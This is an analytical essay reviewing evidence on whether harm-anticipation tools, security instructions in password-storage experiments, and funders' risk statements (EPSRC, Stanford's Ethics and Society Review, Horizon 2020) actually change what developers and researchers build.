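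It's less clear whether the students had learned anything. A student who lists stereotyping as a risk minutes after reading a question about it may have discovered something she would otherwise have missed, or may just be repeating the question. Farsight's participants at least had to apply what they had seen to a new product. A better test would have been to ask the students to assess an unfamiliar product a few weeks later, without a form.

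### Concern and responsibility

The students also answered questions about their attitudes, which few of these trials measure. On five-point scales, their average concern about uses of generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Their rating of how responsible machine-learning experts are for addressing the problems rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Half the students changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness, safety or human autonomy, was most urgent for their product.

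The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small and they meant the numbers only as suggestive. Of the 19 students who changed their concern rating, 15 became more concerned, and of the 20 who changed their responsibility rating, 15 gave the experts more responsibility. If increases and decreases were equally likely, splits at least this uneven would occur about 2% and 4% of the time, respectively. The ratings therefore probably did rise, although the students' answers were not independent, because they had just spent an hour talking with their teammates.

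The forms may not have caused the rise. There was no control group, and demand effects are likely in a course on the same subject. An hour of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. The change in values is even harder to interpret. Someone who thinks fairness and safety are about equally urgent could easily pick one before the exercise and the other after it, even if the exercise didn't influence them. The concern question was about generative AI in general, not the product the students had just assessed, so the answers don't show whether they thought the interview chatbot was riskier than before.

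In *RiskLens*, the newest of these trials, 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI, each chose or invented an AI product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored past incidents that the tool had matched to their product, each with a generated scenario, suggested remedies, and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Afterwards, they could revise their diagrams. When participants rated their own plans in a survey, they scored the revised versions higher on all 11 qualities, including completeness, rigour and confidence.

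The trial had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so the ratings only record how participants felt about their own work. Most people who have spent an hour or more improving a plan will say that it has improved. One participant said that their early judgements had been gut feelings, and that the incident reports made those judgements feel more defensible. That could reflect better reasoning, but people can also find sources for a judgement that was wrong from the start. Participants also grew more confident that they had assessed the risks well, which might even be a problem. A pre-mortem, by contrast, tends to make people less confident in a plan. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people feel confident about incomplete lists too.

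The diagrams are better evidence, because they show what changed. One participant's diagram, for example, began with technical risks and later included ethical and governance concerns as well. The trial's most impressive figures measure the quality of RiskLens's recommendations, not changes in participants' thinking. The language model GPT-4o rated the incidents that RiskLens recommended above those from a simpler text-matching method in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 91.4% after the researchers added criteria suggested by participants. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the recommender, so this evaluation was not fully independent, though a human rater's choices matched GPT-4o's in 43 of 50 comparisons.

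### Catalogues and striking stories

Some tools mainly give people more harms to consider. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a searchable catalogue of about 5,700 harms, which a language model extracted and summarised from articles in technology magazines. Nine computer scientists who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed the harms of their field, first by writing down everything they could think of, then by searching the web, and finally by using the catalogue.

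| Source of harms | New harms (mean) | Time spent (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 6.11 | 7.5 minutes |
| Web search | 3.88 | 8.2 minutes |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 10.5 minutes |

The BLIP catalogue did well considering that participants used it last, after they had already given the obvious answers. An expert on social media, who had already listed 17 harms, realised only then that governments could censor people by having controversial topics deleted. But participants had BLIP open as they wrote, so the third count partly measures what was in the catalogue. That count resembles step 2 of the Farsight trial, with no equivalent of step 3. A smaller study is closer to what developers need. Six other researchers used BLIP to look for consequences relevant to their current projects. All of them found several, in less than 15 minutes on average, and they could act on some of these consequences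 immediately.

Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 harms across five scenarios and judged only 7% to be nonsensical or not harmful. In the hiring scenario, crowdworkers and GPT-3 each covered about 11 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and together they covered nearly 14. The researchers therefore recommend using both sources. However, the combined set contained twice as many answers, and doubling the number of crowdworkers might have worked equally well. Nine responsible-AI professionals then reviewed the results, and all of them found sensible harms that they doubted they would have thought of. This is encouraging, given their expertise. But none of them were asked to fill in an assessment afterwards, with or without the tool, so the study did not test whether the tool improves assessments.

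Volunteers for such studies often already care about responsible AI, so Nahar and colleagues tried to recruit practitioners who didn't prioritise it. They advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation, got 291 responses, and used a survey to screen respondents. The 29 participants whose data they could use worked on their own projects, and most had no special commitment to responsible AI. Each participant completed one part of Microsoft's impact assessment without help. For a second part, they read AI-generated stories about how their product might cause harm.

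Some participants read ordinary stories, and others read "sticky" ones, which the researchers designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours during the annual shareholder meeting. Participants who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

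The ordinary stories were equally long and also about the participant's own product, so this comparison isolates the effect of story type better than a before-and-after design would. But the multiples might make the effect sound larger than it is. If ordinary stories led only one reader in five to add a category, "five times as many" would mean one added category per reader. Even so, getting an indifferent engineer to spend longer on the question is an achievement, because data scientists mostly ignored the forms in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed beforehand.

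The stories may distort people's sense of what is likely. The system is designed to generate unusual scenarios and keep the two most severe. In a larger sample, GPT-4o judged 89% of sticky stories relevant to the product, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. A developer who has read about a lift trapping someone may start looking for spectacular failures, even though the main harm of her CV tool is that it ranks a few good applicants too low each week. Far-fetched stories could also backfire, as atypical examples sometimes do.

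### Whether a longer list is a better one

Counting harms is reasonable because a longer list is more likely to include a harm that will occur. If each harm a developer names has a 5% chance of occurring, a list of six has about a 26% chance of including at least one that does, and a list of nine has about a 37% chance. On that assumption, the roughly three extra harms that Farsight users gained would be worth having.

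Counting the harms each developer names assumes that the later ones are as good as the earlier ones, which is doubtful, because the developers in Jørgensen's experiments tended to write down the most severe risks first. Developers can also raise their count by splitting one idea into several. A developer who writes that the CV tool might leak addresses, phone numbers and salaries is credited with three harms, and a colleague who mentions only career gaps is credited with one, but the colleague's answer is probably more useful.

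Wang and colleagues also tried to measure quality by having seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the researchers, rate 989 harms without knowing which tool had produced them. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity. The average scores of the harms people named unaided didn't change significantly after they used any of the tools. The researchers took this to mean that quality had stayed the same while quantity rose.

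However, the raters barely agreed with each other. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here it was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant had written that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this at 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. The scores were so noisy that the researchers could have missed a noticeable change in the harms, for better or worse. The scores also don't measure the participants' own risk perception, because nobody asked them whether they now thought the features were more dangerous.

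More training for the raters might not fix this, since people disagree about what counts as harm. Some Farsight users thought that an AI maths tutor harms students who don't use it and feel left behind, while others objected that going without an AI feature can't harm people. In *Beyond Templates*, a plan for a study of such disagreements, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) recalls teaching ethics at a prominent AI organisation where some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias and people relying too much on AI. She argues that impact assessments tend to assume that practitioners share an understanding of harm when they don't.

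Researchers could avoid some of this disagreement by using products whose harms are already known, as in the pre-mortem experiment with the torpedo fuse. They could take a system from an incident database, describe it as it was before launch, and check whether participants name what later went wrong, how high they rank it, and how many false alarms they list. A tool that helped people name the real problem and rank it near the top would be more valuable than one that added a few plausible harms to the bottom of the list.

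Such tests are rare partly because researchers have been asking whether people like the tools. Berman and colleagues found that evaluations mostly concern usability. They also see weaknesses in researchers' choice of tasks and participants, and recommend borrowing methods from trials in medicine and education. Usability matters because developers won't open a tool they hate, but it can be a misleading guide to whether a tool works. Farsight's users found it easier to use than the written guide, yet some said that thinking about harm was uncomfortable, and a tool could become more pleasant by sparing them that thinking. None of these trials followed a product to completion to see whether it was safer, whereas in experiments on password storage researchers read the code that developers had written.

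Long lists also have drawbacks. One Farsight user felt scared and overwhelmed by the number of possible harms, and another was anxious because there seemed to be so little anyone could do about them. A third said people have an "empathy quota", so worrying about harms they can't address could displace more effective work. Wang and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff who hear too many alarms they can't act on begin to ignore them.

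Adding a remedy to each harm might help, and several of the professionals who tried AHA! asked for this. Buçinca and colleagues prefer to keep harms and remedies separate, because people who start solving the first problem may stop looking for others. That makes sense for a brainstorming session, but someone still has to return to the list afterwards. A long list can help get that work funded. One professional thought that showing an executive 700 potential legal problems might get the project a bigger budget for lawyers.

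### Whether AI suggestions replace the developer's thinking

If a tool can list hundreds of possible harms in a few minutes, developers may stop trying to think of any themselves. The professionals who tried AHA! disagreed about how much this matters. Some said that product teams have no training in anticipating harms and need somewhere to start. Others wanted teams to try to come up with harms on their own first and use the tool only to check for gaps. One wondered whether a complete assessment that someone had copied and pasted was better than a patchier one whose writers had learned to "flex this muscle". Several pointed out that teams using the tool have to review harms instead of thinking them up, which can be just as demanding. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using it mainly as a second check.

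Only the Farsight trial directly tested whether people can still name harms themselves after using the tool, and its results are reassuring. Participants named more harms afterwards than before, which suggests that the AI's suggestions had not replaced their own thinking. Many had also added harms of their own while using the tool, like the participant who thought of the death threats. Even rejected suggestions could be useful. One participant said a far-fetched use still made it easier to imagine who else might use the product.

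But these participants had a researcher watching them, had to think aloud, and had to choose which suggestions they would report to colleagues. An engineer facing a launch deadline has none of these reasons to read carefully and can export the list and paste it straight into the form. The unaided test also came right after the tool, so it measured what people retain for a few minutes. Nobody has yet tested how developers manage without such a tool after using it for a year.

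Shared forms and tools could also make everyone's lists alike. Students with the same form came up with the same new worries, and companies that rely on the same language model could all overlook the same harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Farsight's suggestions may reflect biases in the model and in the prompts they wrote for it. But people's own lists are already quite similar, since AI researchers left to themselves mostly write about bias and privacy. The tool's suggestions can fall short of careful reflection and still improve on the two sentences a busy developer would otherwise write.

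The order of the steps may matter more than whether a team uses AI. In the BLIP study, everyone spent less than eight minutes writing down their own ideas before opening the catalogue, and they still found plenty to add afterwards. The CV-screening company could do the same with little extra effort. It could also test whether the order matters by having half its teams write their own list before seeing the AI's, while the other half start with the AI's. A month later, all the teams would assess a new product without any help. If the teams that had started with the AI's list named fewer of the harms that mattered, that would support the professionals who wanted to start with a blank page.

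## Experiments that inspect the code developers write

In experiments on password storage, researchers measure design change by collecting and scoring developers' code, which the trials of harm-naming exercises did not do. But in most of these experiments, the researchers told developers to address a risk the researchers had already identified. Only one experiment had developers write down their own requirements, and the effect was small.

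### How to store a password

A website has to check its users' passwords, but it shouldn't keep readable copies, because anyone who stole the database could then log in as any user. Developers should instead store the output of a hash function, a one-way calculation that turns each password into a string of fixed length. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored string.

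Thieves can still hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches. To hinder them, the site adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, before hashing. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, and thieves can't use tables they computed in advance. Older functions such as MD5 are too fast, so the site should also use a deliberately slow one, such as bcrypt or PBKDF2, which repeats the calculation a thousand times or more. Users hardly notice the delay, but it makes guessing millions of passwords take far longer.

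Researchers at the University of Bonn turned these requirements into a score from 0 to 7, which the later experiments also use. Developers get points for hashing, for salting, for a salt that is random and long enough, for a long enough hash, for enough repetitions, and for a function that uses a lot of memory. A score of 6 meets industry standards. The researchers also count how many developers hashed passwords at all, which is a generous measure because it includes those who used MD5 without a salt, worth only 1 point.

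### Students who heard nothing about security

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a university social network. The researchers told half the students that the study was about password storage and asked them to store passwords securely. They told the other half, the control group, that it was about the usability of Java frameworks. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the experiment to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20. In the control group, two of the 20 students tried to store passwords securely and neither succeeded. In the instructed group, 14 tried and 12 succeeded, nine of them with a score of 6.

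Ignorance explains only some of this. Eight of the control students didn't know that hashing and salting were important for storing passwords. But three said they had cared more about getting the code to work, three knew their code needed security but didn't say why they had left it out, and two said it wasn't part of the task. The other four had tried and failed, or wrongly thought the passwords were already safe. In the interviews for the first study, most control students could explain in detail how they would hash and salt a password. Several thought that in a company somebody else would take care of it, and one said, "There is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things."

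Six of the 20 students who were instructed to store passwords securely never attempted it, mostly because they were still struggling to get the rest of the code working. One student from the first study said "I'm lazy" when the interviewer asked why he had stored the passwords in plain text.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the instruction, because the control students believed that the researchers were interested in something other than security, and no real user would suffer if they did a bad job. More than half of the students whose code was insecure said they would have done better for a real employer.

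### Freelancers who thought the job was real

To test whether developers store passwords more securely for a real client, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers online to finish the registration code for a sports photo-sharing site, and asked about half of them to store passwords securely. They excluded one freelancer from the comparison because he guessed that it was a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers asked for secure storage hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 others. Only five of the first group and two of the second scored 6 for security. So a real client made little difference, if any, to developers who hadn't been asked to store passwords securely.

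The instruction may also have affected who took the job. The researchers assigned freelancers to a group before offering them the work. At €100, 11 of the 31 freelancers asked to provide secure storage accepted, compared with 12 of the 18 who weren't. Some who declined may have known little about security, and their absence would make the instructed group look better.

Whenever a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers sent a short message pointing this out and asking for secure storage. Eighteen freelancers got the message, and 12 of them hashed the passwords. The 18 took a median of about three hours. One replied that it was "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes, while another wanted an extra €20. Many said that a client who wanted security should put it in the requirements.

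But developers who are asked for security don't always know how to provide it. Only four of those 12 reached a score of 6. Over the whole study, eight freelancers used Base64, which rewrites data in ordinary characters that anyone can quickly decode. One of them thought the result was "very tough to decrypt". Six others encrypted the passwords, so anyone who found the key could read them all, and almost all of these freelancers built the key from the website's name. Clients who knew nothing about security would see a jumble of characters in the database and think the developer had done what they asked.

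### When an AI assistant writes the code

The Bonn group repeated the experiment in 2020 with developers employed by companies in Germany. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* that the instruction again made a significant difference. They wanted to know whether it still does now that developers can get code from an AI assistant, so they gave the registration task to 21 students and 80 freelancers, all of whom knew they were in a study. They randomly assigned participants to receive no instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool of their choice, an instruction to store passwords securely, or both instructions. Participants who weren't told to use an AI tool were still free to use one, and many did.

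The table compares first submissions across the experiments with students and freelancers.

| Developers | Hashed, no security instruction | Hashed, security instruction | Scored 6 or more, no security instruction | Scored 6 or more, security instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2018 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Freelancers, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
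| Freelancers, 2026, free to use AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Freelancers, 2026, instructed to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The security instruction still worked, and using an assistant was no substitute for it. Among freelancers who reported using an assistant, 22 of the 24 with a security instruction hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with only 3 of the 22 without one. A few of those without the instruction may have used the assistant only later, when they revised their code. The assistants could explain hashing well, but most people didn't ask about it.

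Screen recordings of the students show how this happened. One student, whose only instruction was to use AI, asked ChatGPT about validating passwords. The answer recommended bcrypt among several suggestions for making the code work, and the student adopted all of them except bcrypt. Another student, who had both instructions, asked how to hash a password. ChatGPT suggested bcrypt with a salt, but the student couldn't install the library and asked for a method that didn't need it. The replacement was a fast hash with no salt, and it scored 2. So an AI tool can show a developer a risk and even its remedy without changing the product, which is a reason to doubt that AI-generated lists of harms will work by themselves.

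Yardim and colleagues conclude that assistants improve security when developers also have clear instructions. Among freelancers given both the AI and security instructions, all 13 who used AI hashed the passwords, compared with one of the seven who didn't. But those seven had disregarded the AI instruction, so they may have read the security instruction carelessly too. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, and it shows no benefit from adding the AI instruction. Freelancers with both instructions averaged 3.3 points, and those with only the security instruction averaged 4.0.

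The student results are more favourable to AI. Four of the five students given both instructions hashed the passwords, compared with one of the six given only the security instruction. Most of those six never got the registration feature to work, so an assistant may help weaker programmers by leaving them time for security. With groups this small, a few unusually good or bad programmers could also explain the difference.

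The students took part in late 2023 and the freelancers in the first half of 2024, so their AI assistants were much weaker than current ones. An assistant that hashes passwords without being asked would make the instruction less important for this task, but it might not help with risks that depend on facts it doesn't have, such as who will use the product.

Again, the freelancers who submitted readable passwords were asked to fix them. Of the 32 who had started without a security instruction, 28 then hashed the passwords. The group that had started with no instructions at all ended with an average of 5.2, slightly above the 4.6 of the group that had only the security instruction from the start. For this task, inspecting the work and asking for a correction was about as effective as asking for security in advance. This depends on the inspector recognising the problem and the developers accepting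 the correction. Six of the 41 freelancers who got the request declined to resubmit, and most of them mistook Base64 for protection.

These experiments also show that developers' predictions about their own behavior are unreliable. In the 2026 experiment, 31 of the 40 freelancers given a security instruction said they would have stored passwords securely without it, but only six of the 40 who had no such instruction did. In the 2019 experiment, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely whether or not the client asks, but 14 of them had just submitted insecure code. Most evaluations of risk elicitation have no code to check such answers against.

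### Writing a specification first

Developers might think of security themselves if they had to plan before coding. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 people recruited through an online research platform. The researchers asked everyone to write code that stores a user's password, in any programming language or in rough pseudocode. Before coding, 61 participants had to write a specification, in any form they liked, describing how the password should be stored and any special requirements. The other 77 started coding immediately. The researchers didn't tell either group to make the storage secure.

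Participants who wrote a specification averaged 1.03 points out of 7, and the others averaged 0.47. About 44% of the specification group earned at least one point, compared with 34% of the other group. Two participants reached 6, both in the specification group. The difference in scores is statistically significant but small. In random pairs with one participant from each group, the specification group's participant would score higher only 17 percentage points more often than lower, and many pairs would tie.

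The averages aren't comparable with those from Bonn, because someone who wrote "hash the password" in pseudocode lost points for the details they left out. About 78% of participants said they had little or no experience with cryptography, and one insisted on storing the passwords in alphabetical order. Professional developers might get more out of a specification, or they might already plan well enough without one. Of the 77 people in the comparison group, 43 said afterwards that they had written some kind of specification anyway. If they had, the experiment would understate the benefit of planning, but Hallett and colleagues suspect that some of them wrote it only after the researchers asked.

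The effect might be small because a specification describes what the writer wants the code to do, and someone who isn't thinking about thieves will probably just describe code that saves and retrieves a password. None of the participants mentioned a security standard in their specification, although many seemed to know that some best practice existed. People in the fault-tree experiment had similar trouble noticing what was missing from a diagram.

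After the coding task, Hallett and colleagues asked participants whether they had considered any threats to the stored passwords. About 55% said yes, and many described sensible ones, such as leaked databases and attackers who crack hashes. Yet 62% of all participants had written code that scored 0. Some participants seem to have thought about security only when asked. One who had stored the password in plain text then explained that the best practice is to store a salted hash with a different salt for each password. Code that did this would have scored at least 3 points.

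### Telling developers about a risk and asking them to find it

The Bonn experiments and their 2026 repeat tested requests like "please store the password securely." A client who writes this tells the developer what the risk is, that the client cares about it, and that dealing with it is part of the job. A funder or conference that asks "how could your work cause harm?" leaves the developer to find the risk, and often doesn't say whether she is expected to act on it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that developers respond to specific requirements, but poor evidence that impact statements or risk registers change products.

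Hallett and colleagues came closer to testing a question like the funder's, but they asked for requirements, and asked about threats only when it was too late to change the code. None of these researchers asked developers, before they started coding, what could go wrong. Developers do answer that question in threat modelling, though usually in a team and with follow-up. A direct test would add a group to the password experiment and ask its members, before they coded, what could go wrong with the feature and what they would do about it. If this group did nearly as well as the instructed one, developers would need only a prompt to use what they know. If it did no better than the control group, somebody would have to turn developers' answers into requirements.

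An accident during the first Bonn study suggests that some questions can change what developers do. In a pilot, some control-group students finished their code, opened the final survey and saw questions about secure password storage. They then went back and secured the passwords, although nobody had asked them to. In the 2018 study, four control students looked up how to store passwords securely while filling in the survey. But the survey questions named the risk, much like asking the CV-screening team "Have you tested the scores of applicants with career gaps?", which gives away what the team was supposed to discover. A checklist written by someone who knows the common failures might have the same effect, and an open question might not.

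Still, the password experiments support one assumption behind risk elicitation, that developers often know more than they use. Many of the control students understood hashing but didn't connect it with the task, or didn't think anyone wanted it. A question about risks could help them make the connection, and a manager who acts on the answers could show them that security is wanted. Developers who wrongly believe that Base64 is secure have a different problem, because they could sincerely write "we protect users' passwords" on a risk form.

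### How far passwords resemble other risks

Password storage suits an experiment because experts agree on the answer and researchers can score a solution without waiting for a breach. The harm is uncontroversial, free libraries provide the remedy in a few lines of code, and the product works just as well afterwards. An instruction to store passwords securely is therefore about as likely to work as an instruction about any risk, yet between a fifth and two-fifths of the instructed students and freelancers in the table didn't hash the passwords at first.

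Social harms usually have no standard fix like bcrypt. If the CV-screening company told its developers to "rank applicants fairly", they would first have to decide whether applicants with career gaps should reach the recruiter's first screen as often as others, or only as often as others who would do the job equally well. Their hiring records would not help them apply the second definition. A remedy might also lower the accuracy figure that the sales team advertises. The instruction would probably have some effect, but the developers could easily choose a measure that looks reassuring, much as some freelancers made passwords look scrambled.

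The resemblance is weaker still for catastrophic risks. A team whose model might help someone design a pathogen can't look up the correct safeguard on a programming forum, and may never find out whether the one it chose would have worked. The team may have to delay the release or drop a capability, which is a much bigger sacrifice than the three hours a typical freelancer spent adding security. A developer who did that work without complaint for €200 might resist an instruction that threatened the whole project.

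Open questions are most useful when the risk is unfamiliar, because nobody can write an instruction about a harm that nobody has thought of. The password experiments are least informative about such risks. Once developers have named a risk, a manager can combine the two approaches. If the CV-screening team lists applicants with career gaps as people the tool might harm, the manager can add "compare their scores with other applicants' before launch" to the requirements and check the results. The developers would then have a specific task and someone checking their work, as the freelancers did, but they would still have to work out what to do if the scores were unfair.

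## Risk statements required before research is funded

Research funders are well placed to require researchers to address the risks they name. Funders can ask about risks before anyone has collected data or written code, when plans are still easy to change, and can withhold money until they get a satisfactory answer. A British research council asked about risks but gave the answers little weight. Stanford University asks and also withholds funding until the answers are satisfactory.

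### Nanoscientists list laboratory hazards

Around 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British funder, first had nanoscience applicants list the wider impacts of their work, in a competition for research on capturing and using carbon dioxide. Applicants submitted the list as a risk register, in which they also judged the level of risk and uncertainty.

In *Responsible Innovation*, Owen and Goldberg (2010) found that applicants filled in the risk registers conservatively. Most entries concerned the health of the researchers themselves, who would be making and handling nanoparticles and building prototype devices. Applicants named few wider effects on the environment and no future effects on society. They could identify and manage the laboratory risks with reasonable certainty. A chemist can list inhaling particles as a risk and working in a fume cupboard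 as the precaution. It is much harder to write a similar entry for the risk that cheap carbon capture gives governments an excuse to keep burning coal.

Some applicants dealt with the uncertainty by planning to look for risks during the project. They brought in investigators from outside engineering and nanoscience to study the technology's wider consequences or to do life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. A few of these teams also planned to consult the public or other interested groups. Owen and Goldberg associate such plans with a strong commitment to responsible innovation, which the applicants may well have had before they saw the register. The applicants also had a financial reason to make such plans, because Britain's funder of social science had offered money for good social research within the projects.

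The registers probably had little influence on who won funding. Peer reviewers read them, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion, according to a summary of a workshop about the pilot (EPSRC, 2010). The summary mentions no award that was decided by a register. An applicant with excellent science presumably risked little by giving few details in the register. Workshop delegates generally supported the idea but worried about hindering creative research. They also thought that whole research programmes should examine wider risks, since a single project can't do much about them. One suggestion was to start a linked project six months after the others, with members from the original teams and from other disciplines.

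EPSRC later adopted a broader framework called AREA, for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. *The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's Commitment to a Framework* dates EPSRC's formal commitment to October 2013. UKRI, the national body that now includes EPSRC, describes the last step as using the others to influence the direction of the research. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, found that the ideas had taken hold at EPSRC by 2013, but only to a limited extent among university researchers. One of the forces they discuss is decoupling, in which an organisation officially adopts a policy but its daily work changes little.

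In *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* (2023), Rose, Shortland and colleagues at Cranfield University set out to investigate whether the framework affects research in practice. They remark that few people had studied whether training in responsible innovation changes what researchers design. They interviewed and surveyed people with EPSRC funding. The published survey data contain 138 responses from autumn 2022, 103 of them from PhD students. The team recruited through social media, interviewees and the staff of doctoral programmes, so people with no interest in the subject could easily ignore the invitation. A survey of this kind can show whether researchers know the framework and believe it helps them, but finding out whether it changed their projects would require comparing them with similar projects that had a different funder.

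### Stanford holds back the money

Federal rules require institutional review boards, the research ethics committees at American universities, to ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many AI projects have no human participants and so need no board approval. The philosopher Debra Satz pointed out this gap in an email about a rejected grant application. In Stanford's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls that her remark gave him the idea for the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

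The ESR began in 2020 in partnership with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants to researchers at the university. Bernstein told Stanford HAI that the ESR's organisers had "one point of leverage", which was when researchers apply for internal funding.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works. Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal. HAI judges the proposals on their merits and forwards the ones it wants to fund to a panel of professors, who in the first year came from nine departments, including anthropology, history and medicine. At least two panellists, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, read each proposal, write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The scores, which the researchers never see, help the chairs decide which proposals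 the whole panel should discuss. All the researchers receive the comments, without the panellists' names, and some have to reply before the panel will recommend their project. HAI then makes the final decision and releases the money.

The prompt for the statement has two parts. In the first, researchers describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce each risk, and explain how they will follow it in their own project. If the developers of the CV-screening tool applied, they might write in the first part that the tool could rank parents with career gaps too low. In the second, they could write that developers should test hiring tools on people with unusual careers, and promise to recruit 200 such people for a test.

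In early versions of the process, researchers named possible problems and then argued that these were unlikely, to make the project seem less risky. Bernstein and colleagues therefore began asking for specific ways to reduce each risk. An argument that a risk is small can be correct, but applicants who need the grant are poor judges of that, and panellists can check a promised step more easily than an estimate of how likely a problem is.

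One disadvantage of the change is that researchers get little practice or help in judging how much a risk matters. One medical researcher complained that the hard part was deciding how important each concern was, and that the ESR hadn't helped with it. Writing the second part could also undo some of the worry caused by the first, as in the pre-mortem experiment, where students' confidence recovered after they proposed solutions. Bernstein and colleagues didn't measure researchers' risk perception, so nobody knows whether the people who wrote these statements ended up more or less worried.

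### From a worry to a commitment

One of the first projects to go through the ESR was a proposal by medical and electrical engineering faculty to detect stress in people at work noninvasively. In their statement, the researchers recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. They wrote that they would take privacy and users' control seriously, but gave no principle or design feature that would prevent this misuse.

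The panellists asked which features would address the risk. One also directed the researchers to earlier work on giving participants their own stress results. After meeting one of the chairs, the researchers sent a written response about protecting the data. This did not address the original problem, because storing data carefully at Stanford would not stop a company from selling a similar sensor to employers. Eventually, the researchers promised that every paper from the project would explain how the design preserves privacy and why that matters. The panel judged that this promise and the discussions were appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended the project.

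The researchers had named the surveillance risk before the panel read their proposal, so the panel contributed by repeatedly asking what they would do about it. Anyone can check whether the researchers kept their eventual commitment by reading their papers. But the commitment only covers what they publish, and the sensor itself may not have changed. The commitment will protect office workers only if companies read the papers and decide to copy the privacy features, which could make their product less attractive to the employers buying it.

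In a larger project, on AI tutors for schools, the researchers made promises that were closer to design changes. They had written that their tools would help teachers have more impact, and the panellists asked what would make the tools better at supporting teachers than at replacing them. The panellists also saw a risk in training a tutor to keep students engaged over a long period, because the software might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, many of them from poorer families. The researchers agreed to design every system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room, and to test whether it worked for diverse groups of students. They were less definite about dropouts, saying that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research and promising to consult experts on educational equity.

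Even with the new second part, the panel sometimes let an argument about likelihood pass. Another team proposed AI models for remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites or aircraft) to support sustainability work. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own. The panellists objected that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, and that the researchers were assuming malicious users would prefer other data. They made some suggestions but didn't require a reply.

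### What the panel noticed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported every proposal.

Bernstein and colleagues grouped the risks in the 35 seed proposals by theme. For each of the most common themes, the table gives the number of proposals in which the researchers raised it and the number in which panellists added it because the researchers hadn't.

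| Theme | Raised by researchers | Added by panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an institutional review board | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Use for harmful purposes | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The second row resembles the British result in that these researchers also named risks their institution had already taught them to manage. Fourteen teams wrote about issues such as participants' consent and data security, which another committee already handles. Stanford's organisers describe a team developing wearable robots that had thought carefully about the safety of its test subjects but hadn't considered users' privacy outside the laboratory. But the Stanford researchers also named harms to society, which the British applicants never did. The prompt's reference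 to society, groups within it and the wider world may be one reason, although the two sets of applicants also differed in field, country and decade.

Panellists raised at least one new risk in 26 of the 35 proposals. A second reader can therefore usually add something to a one-page statement, but the researchers hadn't necessarily overlooked all these risks. One engineer said their team had already thought of most of the points in the panel's comments. Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, and eight said the process had raised issues that were new to them.

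The panel raised new risks much more often than it suggested solutions. It suggested a way to reduce a risk in only six cases and a possible collaborator in two. It raised new risks in 18 of the 25 projects that it passed without asking for a reply, and those researchers did not have to act on the comments.

A much larger set of European funding data also suggests that reviewers find risks beyond those applicants declare. In Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, applicants completed an ethics checklist, and outside experts then reviewed the proposals shortlisted for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the issues each group identified in 4,936 proposals. Applicants had declared about 8,000 issues, and the experts identified about 18,300. In the physical sciences and engineering,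 the experts found more than three times as many as the applicants.

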